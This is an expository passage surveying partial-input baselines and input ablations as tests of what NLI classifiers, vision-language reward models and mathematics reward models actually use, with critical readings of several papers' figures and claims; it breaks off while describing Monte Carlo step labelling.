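A dataset can be badly flawed even when a hypothesis-only model does no better than chance on it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) constructed such datasets in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. In the first, every SNLI hypothesis appears three times, once with each label, and the premise is the name of the label. A hypothesis-only model can't beat chance because the same sentence carries all three labels, but a model that sees both parts can score 100% by copying the premise.

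A premise-only baseline would expose that trick, so Feng and colleagues split the clue between the two sentences. They added one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F), and let the combination determine the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Premise has C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
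| Premise has E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each label appears once in every row and every column, so neither code word alone predicts the label. A model that sees both can memorise the nine combinations and label every example correctly without understanding a sentence. A set in which the code words were all a model could learn from would still count as balanced.

Feng and colleagues then looked for patterns of this kind in the real SNLI. They trained a BERT classifier on the hypothesis plus the last noun of the premise. It scored 74.6%, compared with 70.10% for the hypothesis alone and 88.28% for the hypothesis with the full premise. The hypothesis-only classifier got 29.9% of the test pairs wrong, and these are the pairs that would have counted as "hard". The gain of 4.5 points from adding one noun equals about 15% of them.

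One of those pairs has the premise "A young boy hanging on a pole smiling at the camera" and the hypothesis "The young boy is crying." The correct label is contradiction. Given only the hypothesis, the model answered "entailment". The training examples with the most similar representations were pairs such as "Young boy crying in a stroller" with "A boy is crying", where entailment is correct. When the model was also given the word "camera", most of the closest examples were instead captions of children smiling at a camera, which workers had contradicted by writing that the child was crying. The model got the right answer from the pairing of "camera" with "crying", although its input did not mention a smile.

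Feng and colleagues call the pattern an artifact because a person would learn almost nothing about crying from the word "camera". Some last nouns are better evidence, such as "beach" at the end of a premise, which gives some support to "People are outdoors". Ordinary inference may therefore account for part of the 4.5 points. The camera example still shows that real data can contain a shortcut available only when a model is given part of each sentence.

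Word overlap is a simpler case, which a model can check only if it sees both sentences. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses consisted entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses.

A baseline can also miss patterns in the half it is given. *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, has one test set written by ordinary annotators and another by experts. Hypothesis-only models trained on just the ordinary annotators' sentences scored up to about 60% on the first set and as much as 14 points lower on the second. The gap suggests that the experts left fewer clues, but they may also have had habits that the models had no chance to learn, as the paper acknowledges.

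### Training on half the input or deleting it later

A partial-input baseline gives a lower bound on how well one part of the input predicts the label in a dataset. Testing what a trained model uses requires changing that model's own input, as Srikanth and Rudinger did when they rewrote premises. Likewise, even if a new model trained only on answers predicts correctness well, that doesn't show whether an existing grader uses the reasoning.

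The easiest intervention is to ablate part of the input at test time. A partial-input baseline also receives incomplete input, but it was trained on such input and has learned to make the most of what remains. The ablated model was trained on complete examples and may never have seen an incomplete one.

Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021), in *NLI Data Sanity Check*, did both with BERT on MultiNLI, removing whole classes of words from the premise and the hypothesis:

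| Words left in both sentences | Trained on full text, tested on reduced text | Trained and tested on reduced text |
|---|---|---|
| All | 83.74% | 83.74% |
| All except nouns | 69.80% | 73.38% |
| Only nouns and verbs | 52.90% | 61.31% |

In the ablation, a model trained on full text lost 31 points when it was given only the nouns and verbs. A model trained on such text lost 22. The nouns and verbs were therefore more informative than the ablation alone suggested, and the full-text model was poor at using them in that form.

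With images, retraining a model on the degraded input can make a large difference. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value. The accuracy of a model trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but models trained from scratch on the degraded photographs reached 63.53%. The degraded photographs therefore still held most of the information needed to recognise the objects, and most of the first model's drop in accuracy occurred because the input was unfamiliar.

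Researchers still draw conclusions about datasets from tests on models that never trained on them. In *SEA-NLI*, a set of inference questions about Southeast Asian cultures, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) gave two existing Gemma models only the hypotheses. The models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were between 21 and 29, below the 33.3 expected from guessing. The researchers concluded that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts. But the Gemma models, unlike a trained baseline, had no chance to learn the dataset's patterns. They may also have answered "neutral" most of the time, which is sensible without a premise. Always answering "neutral" would score about 17 on a set with equal numbers of each label. On the English version of the dataset's normal set, ranking hypotheses by length alone scored 39.0, and a rule based on word overlap between premise and hypothesis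 scored 54.1.

Ablation can change a model's prediction either by removing information the model needs or by giving it unfamiliar input. To separate these effects, Hooker and colleagues recommend retraining the model on the reduced input. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) object that the retrained model is a different model from the one being explained. They argue that the cause is unambiguous for the original model, since its prediction changed because someone removed part of the input.

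They also object that the size of the change under ablation may have little to do with what the model learned. Suppose that BERT learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and a researcher then replaces each word with a mask symbol. That symbol never appeared while the model was learning the task, so the model's response to it depends largely on arbitrary factors such as its random starting weights. Those factors therefore also affect the measured difference between the word and the mask.

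Hase and colleagues propose training the model on incomplete inputs before the test, by adding a second copy of every training example with most of its words masked. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, but raised accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points. An ablation then tests the same model that does the task, on a kind of input it has been trained to handle. The method doesn't work for a grader that can't be retrained. In that case, replacing the withheld part with other real text at least avoids blanks, although a premise taken from an unrelated pair can create a kind of mismatch that was also absent from the grader's training. Srikanth and Rudinger avoided both problems by writing new premises that fitted the old hypotheses, but they had to edit every example by hand.

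## Reward models that score image answers without the image

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, tested reward models that score answers to questions about images, using partial-input baselines and ablations that withheld the image. The results show how these tests work on graders, and how a reward model can perform well while making little use of an input it needs. They don't show whether reward models use reasoning, because the text-only models still received the question and the whole answer, including any reasoning in it.

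### Training and testing with and without the image

Each example consists of an image v, a question q, two answers and a label for the better answer. The reward model gives each answer a separate score r, and the training loss for the pair is

L = −log σ(r(v, q, chosen) − r(v, q, rejected)),

where σ converts the difference between the scores into a probability that the chosen answer is better. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score, so guessing gives 50%.

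Li and colleagues used three existing datasets, whose makers obtained the better and worse answers in different ways:

- VLFeedback has four model-written answers to each question, rated by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images. It supplied 79,258 training questions.
- POVID pairs a correct answer with a version into which GPT-4V inserted errors (16,336 questions).
- RLHF-V pairs a model's answer with a human annotator's correction of it (5,265 questions).

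Li and colleagues built the reward models from InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model, by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score. For each dataset, they trained one model with the images and one without, then tested both models with and without the images on new pairs from the same dataset.

| Training | Test | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average drop (points) |
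|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With image | With image | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% | – |
| Without image | Without image | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% | 1.2 |
| Without image | With image | 86.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% | 1.4 |
| With image | Without image | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% | 2.8 |

The second row is a partial-input baseline. The text alone predicts the labels almost as well as the text and image together but, like a hypothesis-only score, this doesn't show what the full model uses. The last row is an ablation of the full model. Unfamiliar input tends to make an ablated model look more dependent on the missing part than it is, so the unfamiliarity can't explain why the drop is so small.

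On VLFeedback, anywhere from 4.6% to 30.4% of the verdicts could have changed to produce the 4.6-point drop, because some may have changed from wrong to right. On POVID, the full model judged all 400 test pairs correctly with the image and made five errors without it. Any changed verdict had to be an error, so only five verdicts changed.

### Accuracy on the other datasets

All three datasets cover similar tasks, such as describing images and answering questions about them. A reward model that had learned to check answers against images should therefore keep most of its accuracy when it moves from one dataset to another. Li and colleagues' full models often did not:

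| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

The reward models averaged 91.4% accuracy when tested on the dataset they were trained on and 68.1% when tested on a different one. The model trained on POVID scored perfectly on POVID but slightly below chance on RLHF-V. The amount of training data does not explain the differences. When Li and colleagues cut VLFeedback to 3,000 questions, fewer than in either of the other datasets, the model trained on it still averaged 78.8% on the other two, compared with 79.3% for the model trained on all of VLFeedback.

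Li and colleagues attribute much of the loss to text-only shortcuts that hold in one dataset but not in another, and the text-only models also transferred poorly. This explanation assumes that "better" means the same thing in all three datasets, which is doubtful for VLFeedback. GPT-4V rated several qualities of each answer in that dataset, and *VLFeedback* (2024) reports that GPT-4V's preferences agreed with those of human annotators 76% of the time. Different standards explain the failure to transfer between POVID and RLHF-V less convincingly, since both datasets pair a more accurate answer with a less accurate one.

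### Marks left by inserted errors

In *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) created POVID's rejected answers by asking GPT-4V to alter correct descriptions. GPT-4V added objects that often occur in similar scenes, or changed the attributes of objects and the relations between them. One correct description describes two men in a small boat with a television. The altered version adds fishing poles, which are not in the picture, and mentions them three times. For questions that required reasoning, GPT-4V altered the reasoning and sometimes left the final answer correct.

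Without the image, a model can't check whether the men had fishing poles, but it may still be able to pick the correct answer. Li and colleagues observed that the insertions often added descriptive details unrelated to the question, and a reward model could learn to mark down such details wherever they appear. When the researchers slightly reworded both answers in one example, the text-only model and the full model both failed to prefer the correct one. A single constructed example is weak evidence for this particular shortcut, but the text-only model's 99.5% score is much stronger evidence that something in the wording distinguishes the rejected answers.

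Answer length is one clue to which answer was chosen. The chosen answer is longer in only 31.5% of POVID's training pairs, so preferring the shorter answer would be right about two thirds of the time. In RLHF-V the chosen answer is longer in 67.8% of pairs, so the same rule would usually be wrong. When Li and colleagues removed test pairs until length no longer favoured either answer, the text-only models' accuracy fell only slightly. The remaining answers kept their wording, however, including any irrelevant details that GPT-4V added.

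Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DT2IT-MRM*, also warn that reward models trained on inserted errors learn to tell edited answers from originals. They have a single model write all the candidate answers to a question, so that the better and worse ones share a style. If all the candidates are poor, another model writes a better one using the reference answer, and its style could still reveal some labels. A reward model trained on 317,000 of their pairs was 78.9% accurate across three benchmarks, compared with 72.7% for one trained on the same number of pairs from VLFeedback. The two datasets differ in other ways, including the use of reference answers in scoring, so the gain may not come from the shared style.

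Li and colleagues doubt that better data collection can solve the problem, because large datasets contain clues that even people may not notice. They looked for a way to measure the effect of such clues without identifying them.

### Shortcut-Failure Degradation

Their measure, Shortcut-Failure Degradation (SFD), uses a text-only model as a stand-in for whatever shortcuts the text contains:

1. Train a full model and a text-only model on the same dataset, from the same starting weights.
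2. Run the text-only model on a different dataset, and separate the pairs it judges correctly from those it gets wrong.
3. Measure the full model's accuracy on each group and subtract the second figure from the first.

The SFD would be 100 points if the full model always agreed with the text-only model, and zero if the two models' errors were statistically independent. Across the six combinations of training and test datasets, it ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5.

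SFD measures how far the two models fail on the same pairs. Li and colleagues say that it directly quantifies a model's dependence on text-only shortcuts, but the models could fail on the same pairs for other reasons. Some pairs are hard for any model because the answers are nearly equally good, and some have the wrong label. Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong, and that each model independently picks the truly better answer 80% of the time. The full model would then score 78% on the pairs that the text-only model got right and 62% on the rest. The SFD would be about 17 points, although the models shared no shortcut.

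The average of 39.5 is well above that, but the example shows that a gap alone doesn't prove reliance. The same problem affected the "easy" and "hard" pairs in textual inference. A useful control would be to split the test set with an unrelated model of similar accuracy and see whether the gap shrinks. A more direct test would keep both answers the same and change the image so that the other answer becomes correct.

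If the pairs in the second group were merely hard, the full model should score about 50% on them. A score far below that would mean that something is biasing it towards the wrong answer, although wrong labels could also produce such a score.

### Giving more weight to pairs that the text cannot settle

A reward model trained with images could in principle learn to use them even if the text contains a shortcut. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) found in *Learning from Failure* that a shortcut does harm only when it is easier to learn than the intended task. They trained networks on handwritten digits in which each digit almost always had its own colour. When the colours were unrelated to the digits, a network trained to name the digit scored 50.34%, while one trained without the shortcut scored 96.41%. A network trained to name the colour scored 99.97%, because colour was easier to learn than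 shape.

A model can also fail to learn to use an image that it always has if the text gives it an easier way to find the answer. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) trained vision-language models to answer questions using the same images and rewards, but gave one version captions that contained the answers. That version still earned its rewards, but when tested with the image alone, its score on the trained skill had risen by 0.120, compared with 0.323 for the version trained without captions.

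Li and colleagues' remedy reduces the benefit of learning the shortcut. It works as follows:

1. Start with two identical copies of the reward model. The main copy receives the image and the text, and the second copy receives only the text.
2. For each training pair, calculate the main copy's loss, L, and the text-only copy's loss, Lₜ.
3. Calculate the weight w = Lₜ / (L + Lₜ).
4. Train the main copy on w · L, treating w as a fixed number, and train the text-only copy on its ordinary loss.
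5. After training, discard the text-only copy, like the question-only branches used for image questions.

Suppose the main copy gives the chosen answer a 70% probability of being better. The pair's weight is 0.13 if the text-only copy gives that answer 95%, but 0.82, more than six times as much, if it gives 20%. Nam and colleagues had used the same formula, but their second network received the full input and learned the shortcut because its training favoured easy examples.

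Li and colleagues also relate the weight to how much information the image adds about the label. The text leaves some uncertainty about the label, and ρ is the share of it that the image removes. If both copies reach the lowest loss that their inputs allow, the weight is about 1/(2 − ρ), which is 0.5 when the image adds nothing and 1 when it removes all the remaining uncertainty. This formula describes averages, so single pairs can fall outside that range, as the pair with a weight of 0.13 does. A pair can also have a high text-only loss because its label is wrong, and the method then gives it more weight than an easy pair with a correct label.

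Reweighting raised average accuracy across datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%, but lowered it slightly within the same dataset, from 91.4% to 90.2%. The 2-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of InternVL2 gained 6.4 and 6.8 points across datasets. SFD fell in all six combinations for the 8-billion-parameter model.

The gain in accuracy supports the claim that shortcuts caused many of the original errors, because reweighting could hardly fix errors that were due only to wrong test labels or nearly equal answers. The fall in SFD is weaker evidence, since the method emphasises pairs on which the text-only copy fails. Shuffling the same weights among the training pairs would show whether it matters which pairs receive them. The work on visual grounding used random annotations for the same purpose, and the results did not support the apparent explanation.

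Li and colleagues also had the reward models pick the best of 64 answers from InternVL2-8B on three benchmarks, and GPT-4o graded the chosen answers. Reweighting improved the result for all three training datasets on all three benchmarks, although some gains were under one point. On LLaVA-Bench, the score without selection was 73.3. Using the ordinary model trained on POVID, which had a perfect score on its own test set, lowered this to 69.6, while using the reweighted version raised it to 73.8.

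### Judges that prefer the more informative answer

Prompted judges can show a similar weakness without training on these preference datasets. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) asked six vision-language models to choose between two answers, with and without the image. Across two benchmarks, adding the image changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +4.0 points. On one, MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o scored 65.5% without the image and 66.5% with it. Zou and colleagues call this difference an "image reliance score", but it measures how much the image improves accuracy rather than how much the judge relies on it.

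Zou and colleagues then divided the pairs by which answer was more informative, meaning it offered more explanation, context or detail. GPT-4o classified the pairs without seeing the images. As a judge on MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o agreed with the human preference in 85.3% of pairs where people preferred the more informative answer, but in only 26.3% of pairs where they preferred the less informative one. Difficulty alone would not push accuracy so far below 50%. People preferred the less informative answer in only 32% of the pairs, so the judges' overall accuracy remained respectable. When the two kinds of pair were balanced, accuracy fell to around 55%.

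Length again explained only part of the gap between GPT-4o's two accuracy figures, which shrank from 59.0 to 44.6 points among pairs of similar length. The judges did use the image somewhat, and it helped them more when the informative answer was wrong.

The judges were sometimes able to see the mistake. When Zou and colleagues asked them the original question directly, the judges often answered correctly, but then chose the wrong answer when judging. The researchers therefore had each judge correct both answers against the image and merge the corrected answers into a reference before choosing. This raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy on the same benchmark from 66.5% to 75.8%. On pairs where people preferred the less informative answer, its accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, still below chance.

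## Mathematics reward models with the question or the steps removed

A mathematics reward model receives a question and a written solution, which includes the steps and the final answer. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed or replaced these parts and recorded how the scores changed. Removing the question made little difference, and they concluded that reward models mainly check whether a solution is coherent, not whether it solves the problem. But their results with mismatched questions suggest another explanation, that a solution usually reveals most of the question.

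### Four removals and two mismatches

Xu and colleagues tested four open reward models. Two were Skywork process reward models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The other two, an outcome reward model and a process reward model, came from the RLHFlow project and were based on Llama 3.1 8B. For the process models, the researchers used the last step's score as the score for the whole solution.

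The questions came from GSM8K, MATH-500, OlympiadBench, the 2023 Chinese university entrance exam in English, and Minerva Math, a set of undergraduate problems. Models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote several solutions to each question. Xu and colleagues then made six changes to what the reward models received:

- They removed the question and left the whole solution.
- They removed the first half of the steps.
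- They removed the last half of the steps, and the final answer with it.
- They removed all the steps and left only the final answer in its box.
- They shuffled the questions, so that each solution appeared with the wrong one.
- They replaced the numbers in the question with random ones.

The tests on the smaller Skywork model measured how far each change moved its score, up or down. Removing the question generally moved the score least. Shuffling the questions had a moderate effect, and changing the numbers had the largest of the three, especially on GSM8K. Among the removals, leaving only the boxed answer moved the score most.

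### How much of the gain survives

A reward model's scores can change without changing which solution it ranks first. If every solution to a question loses 0.2 points, their order stays the same. Xu and colleagues therefore also tested best-of-N with four of the six changes, leaving out the bare answer and the changed numbers.

The table gives the average accuracy on MATH-500, GSM8K, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote the solutions for the Skywork column, and the much weaker Llama 3.2 1B wrote those for the other two. The percentage in brackets is the share of the reward model's gain that survived the change:

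share kept = (accuracy with changed input − accuracy without a reward model) / (accuracy with full input − accuracy without a reward model).

For the Llama outcome model without the question, this is (32.2 − 24.8) / (35.2 − 24.8) = 0.71.

| Input to the reward model | Skywork process model, 7B (N = 16) | Llama outcome model (N = 8) | Llama process model (N = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 64.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
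| Question and full solution | 67.4% (100%) | 35.2% (100%) | 33.0% (100%) |
| No question | 67.2% (94%) | 32.2% (71%) | 31.1% (76%) |
| No first half of the steps | 66.4% (68%) | 32.2% (72%) | 30.8% (73%) |
| No last half of the steps | 65.5% (38%) | 32.6% (75%) | 29.7% (60%) |
| Shuffled question | 64.5% (3%) | 24.0% (−8%) | 23.2% (−20%) |

Two Skywork averages in the table differ from those reported by Xu and colleagues, because the reported averages don't match their scores for the four datasets. For solutions without the second half of the steps, they report 64.5%, but the four scores average 65.5%. For shuffled questions, they report 64.7%, but the scores average 64.5%. The first discrepancy matters because, by the reported average, the model kept only 3% of its gain without the second half of the steps, rather than 38%.

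The Skywork column gives the strongest support for the claim that the question matters little, and the Llama outcome model gives much weaker support. Removing the question lowered the Llama model's accuracy about as much as removing half of the steps did, and its accuracy fell on all four datasets.

### How firm the Skywork figures are

The 7B Skywork model added only three points to begin with, so small fluctuations have a large effect on the share kept. Without the question, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 86.0% to 84.0%, a difference of ten problems, while its accuracy on Minerva Math rose from 39.3% to 41.9%. The question is unlikely to really help on one set and hurt on the other. The average barely moved partly because these two changes cancelled out.

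The 94% is also the highest of six comparable figures. With the question removed, the 7B model kept 80% of its gain when it chose among 4 solutions, 60% among 8 and 94% among 16. The 1.5B model kept 49%, 89% and 83%. The Skywork models therefore kept about half of their gain in one case and most of it in the other five.

About half of the 7B model's total gain came from OlympiadBench, where the reward model raised accuracy from 41.2% to 47.0%. Accuracy was 46.5% without the question and 41.6% with a shuffled one, so a wrong question was more harmful than a missing one on the benchmark where the reward model helped most. This difference is weaker for the 1.5B model, which kept about half of its gain at N = 16 with shuffled questions. Removing the last half of the steps reduced that model's gain more than shuffling did, although Xu and colleagues describe shuffling as the most harmful change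 for both Skywork models.

The 24.8% baseline without a reward model is also an uncertain zero point, since Xu and colleagues do not say how they generated its answers. If they always took the most probable next word, the baseline could be higher than the accuracy of choosing at random among the samples. The Llama models' results with shuffled questions would then be close to random choice, not worse than it.

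### A missing question and a wrong one

The question must affect the Llama outcome model's scores, because the model kept 71% of its gain without a question and lost all of it with a wrong one. A reward model that ignored the question would give a solution the same score whether the question was right, wrong or missing.

This could still be a reaction to strange input, since the model's training presumably included few solutions paired with unrelated questions. Changing the numbers is a better test because the result still looks like an ordinary problem with an ordinary solution. In an example from *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026), Jeff works 3 miles away and walks there and back 5 times a week, so a solution that reaches 30 miles is correct. If the question is changed to 8 miles and 7 times a week, the same solution is wrong, but a reader can tell only by comparing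 the numbers. Changing the numbers moved the Skywork scores more than any other change to the question, so the model seems to compare the question with the solution.

Xu and colleagues see this sensitivity as a sign that reward models value consistency over correctness. Their own definition of an ideal reward suggests otherwise. For a question x and a solution y, the ideal reward is

r(x, y) = P(y is correct | x).

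For Jeff's problem, the 30-mile solution should ideally get a reward of 1 with the original question and 0 with the changed numbers, so a large fall in score is the right response. Shuffling the questions should similarly lower best-of-N accuracy. If all the candidates for a problem appear with the same unrelated question, they are all wrong, and a perfect grader would have no reason to prefer one to another. Its accuracy would fall to that of a random choice, which is roughly what happened to three of the four reward models.

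If the question is missing, even a perfect grader has to rely on the solution alone. A solution that adds 3 miles each way and multiplies by 5 days still looks sound, so its score should stay high. A grader that checks solutions properly should therefore change its scores little when the question is removed and a lot when the question and solution are mismatched. The experiments can't distinguish such a grader from one that checks only for coherence. Telling them apart would require solutions that are coherent and fit the question but contain an error.

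### Recovering the question from the solution

Without the question, a grader can't tell when a solution is based on a misreading of it. For example, a solution that leaves out Jeff's return journey and gives 3 × 5 = 15 is wrong, but it would look correct for a problem about one-way walks. Removing the question should therefore hurt a grader's performance most when wrong solutions come from misreadings, and little when they come from faulty arithmetic. Xu and colleagues do not separate these two kinds of error. The Llama reward models may have lost more performance without the question because the small model that wrote the solutions misread more questions, but the reward models themselves also differ.

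Some later methods test directly whether a response carries the information in its prompt. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, try to recover a numerical representation of the prompt:

1. Run the response through Llama 3 8B and use a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes the model's internal activity with a small number of active features, to turn it into a list of features, u.
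2. Take the representation of the prompt, x, from a middle layer of the same model.
3. Train a linear decoder to predict x from u, using 20,000 prompts with four responses each. The four responses share what the prompt asked for but differ in style, which encourages the decoder to ignore style.
4. Score a new response by its prediction error, ‖Lu + b − x‖², where L and b are what the decoder learned. A low error means that the response reveals its prompt well.

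Lu and colleagues compared good responses with rewrites that were longer or more flattering. The original had the lower error in recovering the prompt 87.7% of the time, and 93% of the time on mathematics, so padding and flattery apparently make the prompt harder to recover. But when they compared responses people had preferred with ones people had rejected, the preferred response had the lower error only 48.7% of the time overall and 47% of the time on mathematics. This is about chance, so the prompt was about as easy to recover from rejected responses as from preferred ones.

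In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026), a small language model reads only the response and guesses the instruction that produced it. The reward is the F1 score, which measures the word overlap between the guess and the real instruction. F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of words in the guess that appear in the instruction, and R is the share of words in the instruction that appear in the guess.

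Wang and colleagues tried this with 13 models of up to 8 billion parameters, each picking the best of four responses. On a set that tests whether responses stay on topic, the method was right 59.6% of the time on average, compared with 27.3% for the best method that asked the same models to judge directly. On mathematics it scored 27.2%, where picking at random would score 25%. This is because a wrong solution can mention the same details as the right one. Both solutions to Jeff's problem mention Jeff, 3 miles and 5 trips, so the questions guessed from them would be nearly the same.

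These results help explain why a reward model can rank solutions without the question. Right and wrong solutions both contain much of the question, so the model can use what it recovers from them. It can also look for errors that are visible without the question. This is an inference, because neither study tested the reward models that Xu and colleagues used. It could be tested directly by giving those models a question reconstructed from each solution and checking whether their scores match the ones they give with the real question.

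### Off-topic answers and general reward models

Reward models that score everyday requests may be more prone to neglect the prompt. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the usual training on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so a model can often learn which is better from the responses alone. Mao and colleagues therefore divide the reward into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that does not.

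Lu and colleagues found a weakness of this kind in an ordinary reward model with 9 billion parameters. They compared long responses that stayed on topic with equally polite and fluent ones that drifted slightly from the question. The reward model preferred the on-topic response exactly half the time. They then added the decoder's error to the training loss:

−log σ((r_c − r_r) + k(s_c − s_r)),

where r is a response's reward, s is its prediction error, k sets the strength of the correction, and c and r mark the chosen and rejected responses. When the chosen response reveals the prompt better, s_c is smaller than s_r. The loss is then larger, so the model learns more from that pair. With this loss, the reward model preferred the on-topic response 64.2% of the time. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may also reward answers that are on topic but wrong, as the results on mathematics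 would lead one to expect.

General reward models do detect cruder mismatches between prompt and response. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) scored each response with its own prompt and with four random ones. Across six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the response scored highest with its real prompt 88–99% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. When the alternative was a sub-question of the original prompt, the response scored higher with the real prompt only 69–79% of the time. A sub-question is closer to a misread mathematics problem than a random prompt is.

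Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction. Among responses to the same prompt, they measured how many standard deviations the reward changed when the human rating rose by one standard deviation. On HelpSteer, a set of rated responses to everyday requests, the change was between 0.34 and 0.54 with the real prompts and between −0.19 and 0.21 with the generic one. Replacing the prompts removed most of the link between rewards and ratings, and reversed it for some models.

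This is a much larger drop than the mathematics models showed without the question. One likely reason is that the helpfulness of a response depends on what the user asked for, while many mathematical errors are visible in the solution itself. The two tests also differ, because a generic instruction is still a prompt, and a detailed answer may be a poor response to it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note that such an instruction may also be unlike the inputs the models were trained on.

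### A stronger process reward model

Tiwari and colleagues repeated several of the changes on the 7B Skywork model and on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model trained to find the first wrong step. They used solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which people marked where the errors occur. The table shows the average change in score on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Change | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Skywork |
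|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Question shuffled | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added to the steps | −0.78 | −0.15 |

The Qwen model shows the same pattern Xu and colleagues found. Its score hardly fell when the question was missing but fell sharply when the numbers no longer matched. Tiwari and colleagues count the small drop for a missing question as a failure because they think a robust model should penalise it strongly. But removing the question does not make a correct solution wrong, so it isn't clear that the score should fall at all.

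For the Skywork model, a missing question and a shuffled one lowered the average score equally, but the shuffled question hurt best-of-N selection far more. This may be because a missing question lowers all the candidates' scores by similar amounts, which preserves their order, while a wrong question also changes their order.

Both models lowered their scores less for an unrelated question than for a familiar one with different numbers. A grader that checked solutions properly would reject the solution in both cases. Perhaps the models learned to spot wrong numbers because real solutions often contain them, while solutions to unrelated problems were rare in their training data.

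The shuffling results need some caution. Tiwari and colleagues write that the Skywork model reliably penalises shuffled questions and that the Qwen model largely misses them, but their summary table, the source of the figures above, shows a larger average fall for Qwen. The results for changed numbers do not have this discrepancy.

### Incomplete solutions

The experiments with missing steps bear more directly on whether reward models use reasoning. All the reward models in the best-of-N tests did worse when half of the steps were missing, but the task changes in different ways depending on which half is removed. Removing the last half also removes the final answer, so the reward model must predict whether an unfinished solution will succeed. An unfinished solution should be a normal input for a process reward model, which scores each step based on the steps before it. Removing the first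 half leaves the answer, but the solution then begins in the middle and may refer to quantities it never introduced.

The Llama outcome model kept 75% of its gain when the last half of the steps was removed, so it could pick better solutions without the final answer. Either the early steps already contained errors it could detect, or they had some other feature that correlated with success.

The smaller Skywork model's scores changed most when Xu and colleagues left only the boxed answer. This is some evidence that the model did not work out each problem for itself and compare answers, because the missing steps should have made little difference to a model that did. But a bare answer is also unfamiliar input, which could account for much of the change. Best-of-N with bare answers would have been more informative, because it would have measured how often the model could pick the right answer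 without any steps.

A reward model may need the steps to be present without checking whether they are valid. Tiwari and colleagues' last change tests this by adding an unfounded assumption to the steps, for example that two numbers are both greater than 20. The Qwen model's score fell by 0.78 on average and the Skywork model's by only 0.15. Rewording the solution barely changed either model's score, so editing alone does not explain the Qwen model's drop.

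The two models also learned to score different things. The Qwen model looks for the first wrong step, while the Skywork model estimates the chance that the solution will succeed. If the assumption leaves the final answer correct, a high score from the Skywork model may be an accurate estimate of that chance, even though one step is unjustified.

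## Process reward models and right answers with wrong steps

A grader that checks only the answer will usually give the same result as one that checks the steps, because sound steps tend to produce right answers. The results differ when a solution reaches the right answer through a wrong step, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team tested process reward models on 521 such solutions. They found that most open models usually failed to find the wrong step, and blamed how developers label training data and measure success.

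### Solutions with marked errors

The 521 solutions come from the *ProcessBench* benchmark (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Twelve open models wrote solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, and the researchers chose roughly equal numbers with right and wrong final answers. Experts with doctoral-level mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution, or marked the whole solution as sound. They marked only the first error because a later step can be valid in itself but build on a wrong number. Three experts out of at most five had to agree, and the researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, which left 3,400.

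Among solutions with right answers, the share with a wrong step rose with the difficulty of the problems, from 3.5% on GSM8K (7 of 200) to 18.8% on MATH (94 of 500), 32.2% on OlympiadBench (161 of 500) and 51.8% on Omni-MATH (259 of 500).

A grader must identify the step where the first error occurs, or report no error if the solution is sound. Its score is F1 = 2ab / (a + b), where a is its accuracy on flawed solutions and b is its accuracy on sound ones, so a grader that accepts every solution scores zero.

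### How Monte Carlo labels are made

Human step labels are expensive, so many developers generate labels automatically. Zhang and colleagues first followed the common method, called Monte Carlo estimation because it relies on random samples:

1. Collect about 500,000 questions with known answers, and have Qwen models write six to eight solutions to each.
2. Split each solution into steps.
3. After each step, have a model complete the solution eight times from that point.
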